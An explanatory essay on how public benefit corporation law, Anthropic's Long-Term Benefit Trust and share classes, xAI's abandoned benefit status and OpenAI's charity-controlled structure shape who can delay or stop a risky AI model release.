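The board could still break the law by refusing to read the safety report, or by letting a director cast the deciding vote while she owned a large stake in the model's first big customer. Those are mostly procedural failures. A court might make the board decide again, but the board could then read the report, exclude the director and still release the model.

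An ordinary company's directors could probably have waited too, by arguing that a disaster would ruin the brand and cost shareholders more in the long run, but a PBC's directors can wait even if they admit that shareholders will never recover the money lost by waiting. This freedom could matter a great deal in a sale. Delaware courts have held since the 1980s that an ordinary board selling control of its company must seek the best price for shareholders. A PBC's board should be able to accept a lower bid from a buyer who promises to keep testing the models.

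### Who can go to court

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares together. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

At a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is 0.0002% of the shares. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, so a thousand small investors with 25 shares each could sue together. An unlisted company of the same value is much better protected from such suits, because a 2% stake would cost $20 billion. OpenAI's shareholders must meet the 2% threshold until the company lists.

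Members of the public are no more able to sue the directors of a PBC than those of an ordinary company, even if the company harms them badly. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone just because that person has an interest in the named benefit or in the company's conduct. The subchapter also doesn't assign a public official to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. State attorneys general have a say at OpenAI mainly because a charity controls it.

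A campaign group could buy $2 million of shares in a listed PBC and sue as a shareholder. Under the usual rules for suits on a company's behalf, it would have to have owned the shares when the board made the decision it was challenging. It would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision no reasonable person would approve. The law gives other shareholders the right to sue too, but most would have little motive to help, since they often profit when the board neglects everyone else, and a ruling that made the company more cautious might lower the value of their shares.

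In 2021, Dorff and colleagues considered the lack of court decisions on directors' duties one of the main obstacles to wider use of the form. Lawyers worried about takeovers and conflicts of interest, where they had no precedents to follow. Lawsuits could produce those precedents, but the rules above discourage them.

### Reports to shareholders

Shareholders can judge the balance only if they know what the company has done. At least every two years, a PBC must send them a statement of its objectives for the public benefit and for the people it affects. The statement must also include the standards the company uses to measure progress, facts that measure its progress by those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so an AI company could set a goal of publishing more safety research and report success in a year when its products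 became more dangerous.

The statement goes to shareholders, and the company need not publish it or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. Outsiders therefore can't easily count how many Delaware PBCs comply. The best-known figure is for benefit corporations, which must report every year under the standard version of their law. Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study by J. Haskell Murray, who found that only 8% of the companies in his sample had produced a report. The four state laws he examined set no express penalty for not reporting. His figure is old and does not cover Delaware PBCs, but it suggests that companies neglect a reporting duty when nobody enforces it.

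### Joining the form and leaving it

Delaware's legislature at first made it difficult for a company to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. Shareholders who objected to their company becoming one could demand that it buy their shares at a price set by a court, and giving up the status required a two-thirds vote. The legislature removed these special rules in 2020. Both changes now follow the general rule for amending a charter, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

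The easier rules help companies that want to become PBCs, but they also weaken the promise a company makes by becoming one. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon asked what value the form offers once shareholders can abandon it so freely. A controller with a friendly board and 50.1% of the votes could end an ordinary PBC's status without the support of any other shareholder. Leaving becomes attractive when the duty is most inconvenient, so the duty constrains such a controller least at those times.

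Musk's xAI adopted and later dropped Nevada's version of the benefit corporation. The company was formed on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's online business register. Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* first reported its unusual legal form. Its stated purpose was to have a positive impact on society and the environment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law also required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, so on paper xAI would have had to tell the public more than a Delaware PBC does.

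xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of straying from its original mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the state filing that ended it, but the news did not come out until late August 2025, about 15 months later. In the spring of 2025 two law professors, Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, still described xAI as a benefit corporation. They also noted that Musk was its only director, which means that no other board member was there to object.

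xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it gave up the status. The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change, and other AI companies have raised far more as PBCs. But an outsider who had relied on xAI's legal duty would have gone on relying on it for more than a year after it ended.

### What investors and listed companies have made of it

If the duty forced companies to sacrifice a lot of profit, investors who want only a financial return should avoid them. Dorff and colleagues tested this by tracing 707 funding rounds at 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. The companies raised more than $2.5 billion, and most of the largest backers were conventional venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope of a large profit. But these firms invested less at a time, measured by the median.

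| Stage of funding | Median round at a PBC | Median round at other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator (programmes for very new companies) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed (early money to develop a product) | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs' funding rounds were still smaller after Dorff and colleagues controlled for company age, stage, industry and year. Investors may have been wary of the form, but founders who choose it may also have different ambitions or businesses that need less money. The comparison includes only investors who backed at least one PBC, so it can't show how many avoided them. Most of the companies were also small. Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering suggests that buyers will overlook the form if they expect enough growth.

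Public benefit corporations that sell to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million each, roughly twice as much as the others. This could be because customers pay more for a company that seems virtuous, or because companies adopt the label as advertising and then behave like any other company. Dorff and colleagues could not tell which, because funding data do not record how a company treats people.

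The record of listed PBCs has the same weakness. Lemonade, an insurer that raised more than any other company in the study, listed in 2020, and Warby Parker, which sells glasses, listed as a PBC in 2021. Warby Parker was already donating a pair for every pair it sold when it was an ordinary corporation, so the legal duty can't explain the programme. The donations also cost less than they might seem to, because the donated glasses are a cheaper kind than the ones it sells.

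A company that wants a stronger duty can write one into its charter. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compared the charters of 19 PBCs with those of similar ordinary corporations. The 19 were all the current and former listed PBCs, except those that listed by merging with a shell company. Some PBC charters contained several provisions that reinforced the company's commitment, some contained none, and most fell in between. Companies with more experienced law firms tended to have stronger provisions. The study suggests that inexperienced lawyers may have missed the chance to add them, but founders who wanted a firm commitment may also have sought out lawyers who knew how to draft one.

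### Incentives against permission

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) argues that we should not expect corporate leaders to help outsiders at shareholders' expense, even when their duties allow it. Shareholders elect the directors, and leaders' pay and future jobs depend heavily on what they do for shareholders. The article is mainly about ordinary listed companies, but it also applies this reasoning to benefit corporations, arguing that adding a social purpose to the founding documents does not change those incentives.

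In the 1980s and 1990s, most American states passed laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities when someone offered to buy their company. As evidence, Bebchuk and Tallarita cite their study with Kobi Kastiel of more than a hundred sales under such laws. Corporate leaders bargained for higher prices for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but generally won nothing for the other groups.

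Those laws permitted directors to consider outsiders' interests, but a PBC's directors must do so. A conscientious director may take an obligation more seriously than a permission. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a defence of the form, argues that boards that take their balancing duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision. But outsiders cannot enforce the duty and courts will rarely second-guess how a board carries it out, so a board that does not take it seriously has little to fear.

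Defenders of the public benefit corporation can also argue that it protects a board that wants to put the public ahead of profit. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders could sue directors who openly gave up profit for the public, or who turned down a high bid from a buyer planning to scrap the company's safety work. The protection is incomplete, because a bidder who acquires most of the votes can replace the directors and then have the company give up its public benefit status.

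Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that managers can use this protection for their own benefit. Managers lobbied for the state laws of the 1980s and 1990s partly to protect themselves from takeovers, and a board can excuse poor performance by saying it is serving the public. They also expect promises to serve the public to weaken demand for laws that would protect people directly. This effect is hard to measure, but a legislator who believes that an AI company's directors must already protect the public has less reason to regulate the company.

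Their case is strongest where shareholders who want profit choose the board. If people with no shares choose the board, a director can delay a profitable model without angering the people who decide whether she keeps her seat, and the PBC duty helps protect her if shareholders sue.

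## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it pointed to much the same weakness in the public benefit corporation, whose directors answer only to shareholders. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but has no claim on profits.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to intervene in extreme cases, for example if the company's leaders put being first to market ahead of checking a new model for catastrophic risks. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together.

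### The design of 2023

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for flaws in the arrangement and turned the committee into a purpose trust under Delaware law. In 2023 the company created a special class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. It also gave investors in that year's funding round and later rounds the right to elect one director.

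The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest, but also one who asks awkward questions. If a simple majority is enough to decide renewals, three trustees can decline to renew the other two.

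The Class T stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number was to rise over time and as the company raised money, and Anthropic promised that it would reach a majority within four years. The company introduced the Trust's power gradually because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure and believed that young companies work best when few people have a say.

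Anthropic must also notify the Trust before it takes certain steps that could change the company significantly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter: the handover of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the shares. The notice does not give trustees the power to block a step, so those who object have to act through the directors they elected.

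### Trustees and directors in 2026

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to loops, shareholders filled three before the listing, with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' choice, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust filled the other four with Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

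On that list, the Trust reached its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, roughly a year before the deadline. It lost the majority in May, when Kreps resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest in the matter. For more than four months, therefore, his side would have won any vote that split the Trust's directors from the shareholders' directors. The Trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

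Under earlier versions of the charter, the Trust's directors could not decide everything on their own, even with four of the seven seats. According to loops, certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. Four out of seven is 57%, so the Trust's directors would have needed one more vote on those decisions.

The Trust itself has changed almost completely since 2023. Lichtenberg names four trustees in office in late October 2026, with one seat vacant:

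- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security and joined in October

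Only Shah was among the original five trustees. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but by late October he was no longer a trustee. At least nine people have held the five seats in about three years.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic set out a new structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. The company added a special share for the founders just before the listing and kept the one held by the Trust.

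| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up most of the board | No |
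| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F and Class T shares carry votes on different decisions, so we can't add their votes together. The Trust can use its Class T share only to elect the directors it is entitled to choose, while the founders' Class F share carries a vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide. Between them, the Trust and Founder LLC can fill every seat on the board.

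The founders have somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote, because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings on 30 September, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that the company expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering. The founders' 13% of those shares adds at least 6.5 percentage points, which brings them to about 56.6% of the general vote. Issuing more Class A shares would dilute the 6.5 points but not the 50.1%.

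Inside Founder LLC, each continuing founder has one vote, however many shares they still own. Four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share against the wishes of the other three. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and this is almost the only time public shareholders can decide a question. For example, if six founders remain and split three to three, while Class A holders vote 70% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30 and the proposal passes.

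The Class F share ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If only three were left, any two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes at a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Class N shares carry no votes, which keeps voting power from large companies that have their own reasons to influence Anthropic. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public offering. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, which gives them influence even without votes. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

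### The fourth seat

According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. That qualifier seems to matter. After a close reading of the filing, thezvi agrees that the Trust elects most of the board but calls one of its seats "trickier" than the others.

The Trust freely chooses four of the seven directors on the reading most favourable to it. On the least favourable reading, it freely chooses three, and its choice of a fourth needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Both readings fit the claim that the Trust elects a majority, because the Trust casts the vote for the fourth director in both.

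The two arrangements differ in who controls the company. If the Trust needs the founders' consent, each side has three directors of its own and they must agree on who fills the remaining seat, so neither can choose a majority of the board alone. The founders would probably accept any moderate candidate, so in quiet times the two arrangements would produce similar boards. The difference would matter in a serious dispute, when the trustees would want a fourth director willing to vote against management.

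### Who can overrule the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had cited the Trust as a reason to expect the company to put safety ahead of profit, but had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If Anthropic's largest investors could together reach the threshold, the Trust would last only as long as they tolerated it.

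As of 7 October 2026, outsiders still could not check this, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to choose directors in a particular way. In the public charter, loops found no provision that let other shareholders overrule the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. The override therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

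The new share classes appear to have changed who can overrule the Trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can do so if the employees join them, but the founders' 50.1% is apparently not enough on its own. Employees vote on special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

How hard this would be depends on the exact rule. Suppose the override took two thirds of all general votes (an invented figure). The founders' 56.6% would fall about ten points short, so they would need roughly a quarter of the votes that other Class A holders cast. At a threshold of 85%, they would need about two thirds of those votes, and large outside funds could probably stop them. But if the rule requires separate approval from Class F and Class E, four founders and a majority of the employees' votes would be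 enough, and outside investors would have no say.

Anthropic defends the override by saying that the Trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right the first time. A trust that nobody can correct could do a lot of damage. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) calls this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what was intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors, and nothing guarantees that future trustees will be wise.

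This is a good argument for having some override. Anthropic also predicted in 2023 that it would have less need for an override as it gained experience. It has gained little experience so far, because the Trust's first majority on the board lasted only from April to May 2026.

The argument lacks a reason for the founders and their staff to hold the override. People's main worry used to be that outside investors would abolish the Trust to make more money, and a rule that depends on founders and employees addresses that worry quite well. But the Trust exists partly to supervise the managers, including the chief executive and the president, who are both founders. If thezvi is right, the managers can remove that supervision as long as enough of their employees agree.

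Anthropic says its founders are the right stewards of its mission. The Straits Times notes that they left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. Seven people who need a majority are also less likely to act on a whim than one founder who holds all the votes. But the seven are close colleagues, two of them are brother and sister, and they have staked their careers on the same strategy, so they could easily all make the same mistake.

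### A release that the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model in three weeks and the trustees think it needs several more months of testing. Assume that the trustees decide by simple majority and that the chief executive kept the power to break ties after the listing.

The trustees first have to hear about the plan. The known examples of events that require notice do not include an ordinary release, so the trustees might learn of it only if a director or manager told them. They then need three of five votes to act. With one seat empty, as in October, they still need three, and a two-two split means the Trust does nothing.

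Even if the trustees agree, they cannot order anyone to stop. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can explain their concerns to the four Class T directors, but those directors owe their duties to the company, so they must decide for themselves. The directors may also have seen test results that the trustees have not.

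Executives normally decide on releases, so the opponents need a majority of the board to stop this one. The table assumes that the three directors elected by the founders support the release.

| Class T directors | For stopping the release | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four oppose the release | 4 | 3 | The board stops it |
| One sides with management | 3 | 4 | It goes ahead |
| Three oppose it and one seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, and it goes ahead |

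The Trust therefore needs the votes of all four of its directors. If one of them sides with management, the trustees can remove him and elect someone else, but the release is three weeks away and they took more than four months to fill Kreps's seat. The new director would also have to vote against the chief executive on a technical question within days of arriving. If the seat requires the founders' consent, the trustees might be able to remove the director but not replace him with an opponent of the release. The board would then split three to three, and the release would go ahead.

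Suppose that all four of the Trust's directors vote to stop the release, and the board stops it by four votes to three. If four of the seven founders agree, they can use the Class F share to replace the three directors they already elect, but not to remove the Trust's four. They also can't rewrite the charter unless the board proposes the change first. Their remaining formal option is the override, which requires the employees' support.

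Employees might well support the founders. A long delay to the release could lower the value of their shares and of the gifts they have pledged, and their careers depend on managers who want the release. But many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and the employees who gave away the most have the most votes. If the safety staff sided with the trustees, the founders could lose.

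While that argument goes on, the model stays unreleased, so delay helps whichever side won the board vote. Having four independent-minded directors in office before a dispute begins therefore protects the Trust far more than its right to appoint them afterwards, and a vacancy when the dispute begins could decide the outcome.

In a fight like this, people would also apply pressure outside the formal rules. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned five days later after pressure from investors and staff. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the following days assuring investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's charter gives shareholders and employees more orderly ways to respond. But no charter can stop several thousand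 skilled people from threatening to resign, and a director who expects that threat may give in before any vote.

The trustees and directors would at least have some legal protection if they resisted pressure from investors. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its public benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders. An investor who complained about such a delay could not easily claim to have been misled.

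### When most of the founders have left

The founders' special share disappears when too few founders remain, and the employees' Class E shares end with it. Class A holders will then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

At the same time, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies used to adopt such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes has to win two annual elections to get most of the seats. Most large American companies have since dropped them because they also protect bad directors.

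The staggered terms add little protection against a takeover while the Trust exists, because a buyer who owned every Class A share could still fill only the minority of seats that the Trust does not control. They would matter much more if the Trust ended or lost its share. Anthropic's filing would also require directors to follow its public benefit provisions even if the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission.

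The future of the override is harder to predict. If it depends on the founders' and employees' shares, nobody may be able to use it once those shares are gone. The Trust would then be a small group that chooses its own members and controls one of the world's most valuable companies, and no one could remove it. If a supermajority of ordinary shareholders can still overrule the trustees, the trustees will answer to investors, who mostly want a return on their money.

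Five of the seven founders would have to leave before any of this happened. Thezvi thinks it will happen well after Anthropic itself expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the company will make its most dangerous decisions while the founders still have their votes.

### What the trustees know and what they have done

A trustee with no shares in Anthropic can oppose a profitable release without losing money, but she also has to be able to recognise a dangerous one. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human wishes. They also included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in national security.

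The trustees as of October 2026 have distinguished careers in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics, but none is mainly known for work on AI safety. Thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The directors it chose also seem better suited to governance than to AI safety. In October, the board's committee on safety and risk consisted of Narasimhan, a drug company executive, and Liddell, a former government official.

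Choosing people from outside AI can make sense. Narasimhan's industry spends years testing products that could kill people, and Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to decide quickly with poor information. People with established reputations may also find it easier to stand up to a famous chief executive. But they would still have to ask others whether a particular test of a new model was any good, and most of the people who know work for Anthropic.

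The Trust's dependence on the company for information may be its most serious practical weakness. The trustees rely on the company, its directors and required notices to learn what managers already know, including what the models did in testing, which results worried the staff and how long a proper investigation would take. Turnover widens this gap. In late October, two of the four trustees had served for less than five months, while the founders have worked together for more than five years. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could help considerably if they reported to the trustees as well as to management.

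Almost all of the Trust's publicly known actions are appointments. It has put several directors on the board and replaced most of its own members. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced the company to change a decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees have had no reason to object, object in private and management listens, or go along with whatever management wants.

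The empty board seat is the clearest evidence so far, and it does not favour the Trust. The trustees let their majority lapse for months in a year when Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share offerings in history. Finding a good director takes time, and a candidate for such a prominent company may have conflicts of interest to resolve, but the trustees would presumably have moved faster if they had expected to need four votes at short notice.

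The Trust weakens the incentive to please investors that worries Bebchuk and Tallarita, because the directors it elects depend on the trustees for their seats. This protects a cautious director from dismissal by investors, but it cannot make a director cautious. If the trustees show little interest, directors have little reason to take risks on the public's behalf.

### The public benefit fund

Before the listing, Anthropic also promised an initial 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval (RTTNews, *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the final offering price of $83 a share. The board may choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

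Anthropic has suggested that the fund could make large donations to charities, give money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers whose jobs AI changes. The company has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund and the stock pledged by founders and employees bring the portion set aside for the public good to roughly 20%.

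The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's board ultimately directs it, unless the fund's own rules give that power to someone else. The people who might receive the money have no vote on how the fund spends it. The fund can pass some of Anthropic's profits on to the public, but it cannot influence how the company makes them, because the fund's shares regain voting rights only when it sells them.

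Its owner could also change its plans. A board under financial pressure might spend the money slowly, or choose projects that help the company's reputation more than they help anyone else. An independent charity that owned the same shares would have its own directors and legal duties, and a state attorney general could step in if it misused the shares. OpenAI has such a charity, which also appoints the company's board.

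## A charity that controls the company: OpenAI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity, a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has had three forms since then, and the charity has kept formal control in all of them, but its claim on the profits has changed a great deal.

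| Form | Who chooses the people in charge | Who takes the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Charity (2015) | The charity's own directors | Nobody |
| Charity with a capped-profit subsidiary (2019) | The charity's own directors | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the charity |
| Charity with a public benefit corporation (2025) | The charity appoints the company's directors | All shareholders, including the charity, without a cap |

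### From donations to capped profits

A charity has no owners, so OpenAI's early directors had no shares that would rise in value if they released a product quickly, and none to sell to investors. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page whose figures may be unreliable, reports that the founders pledged $1 billion and that OpenAI had collected about $130 million by 2019. Musk gave $38 million of the money collected, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of Tesla. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, and Musk left the board that year.

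In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that limit would go to the charity.

| What her stake would earn without a cap | What she receives | What the charity receives |
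|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |

Below the cap, this investor wants the same things as any other shareholder. The cap would not limit her returns until her money had grown a hundredfold, so in the early years it would hardly have changed her view of a risky release. Once she reached the cap, further growth would earn her nothing, but she could still lose the billion dollars in a disaster, so she would have good reason to be careful. The cap would have made investors cautious only if OpenAI had become enormously profitable, which is also when its systems would probably have been most powerful.

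### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair of the board. The four were Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details.

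The directors didn't need anyone's permission to dismiss Altman, because the charity controlled the subsidiary and neither investors nor employees had a vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him.

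By the following Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed the letter.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed. Under the 2015 structure, employees would have had no shares to sell. The subsidiary that brought in money for the mission also gave the staff a large financial interest in who ran OpenAI.

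If the directors refused to take Altman back, most of the people who understood OpenAI's models might soon be building similar ones at Microsoft, where the charity had no control. Even a director who was committed to the mission and sure that Altman should go could reasonably decide that this would be worse for the public than taking him back.

Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who had tried to replace him, left the board. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, when three new directors also joined, according to NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI's Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle*. D'Angelo is the only member of the 2023 board who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

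A charity's board might hold out in such a fight if it had a respected successor ready, evidence it could publish and enough money to last for a year. OpenAI's directors were badly prepared. They appointed two temporary chief executives in three days and never gave the staff a convincing reason for the dismissal. The employees also never had to carry out their threat, so we don't know how many would have left.

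Money may be the hardest of these for OpenAI to secure. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A company losing that much depends on investors to put in more money, and they might refuse if its board dismissed a chief executive they trusted.

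### How the charity kept control in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to restructure so that the charity would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the plan that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also looked into it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its proposal after they intervened, so that the charity would keep control and the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC).

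Investors were pressing for a new structure too. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI also faced a year-end deadline, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reports that missing it could have wrecked the company's strained partnership with Microsoft. The charity's directors could legally have refused to restructure, but that would have put SoftBank's funding and the Microsoft partnership at risk.

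OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to a memorandum of understanding between the charity and the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, and also the power to remove them. The memorandum does not describe the power to remove as "sole", so someone else may also be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

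The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its public benefit, sells the business or most of its assets, or issues more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for certain acquisitions. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds Class N shares, and only its own board can give them up.

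On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's control is simpler and stronger than that of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Foundation appoints the company's whole board, whereas the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and may need the founders' consent for one of them. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who sits on the Foundation's board or the company's.

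### Safety decisions without shareholders

On most questions, OpenAI's directors have the same loose duty to balance interests as the directors of any other public benefit corporation. But on safety and security, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

In the earlier example of a disputed model, the board of an ordinary PBC could accept the safety staff's estimate and still release the model, by giving extra weight to the $8 billion shareholders would lose by waiting. OpenAI's directors cannot give that loss any weight.

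The directors could still find other reasons to release the model. The mission is to benefit humanity, so they can count what users would gain from having it six months earlier. They might also argue that the mission suffers if a less careful developer takes the lead. Both considerations are legitimate, but a board under commercial pressure could use them to justify a decision it had really made for money.

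The rule protects the public only if the directors also recognise in time that a decision raises a safety question. A board might treat a launch date as ordinary business even though it leaves the testers two weeks instead of two months. Adding advertisements to a chatbot may look like a purely commercial choice until they start to change the advice it gives.

### A committee that can stop a release

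The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the charity and the company in effect lets the committee approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security.

This makes it much easier, at least formally, to stop a dangerous release at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they elect, but OpenAI's committee can block a release without the agreement of the company's board. The model then stays unreleased unless somebody overrules or replaces the committee.

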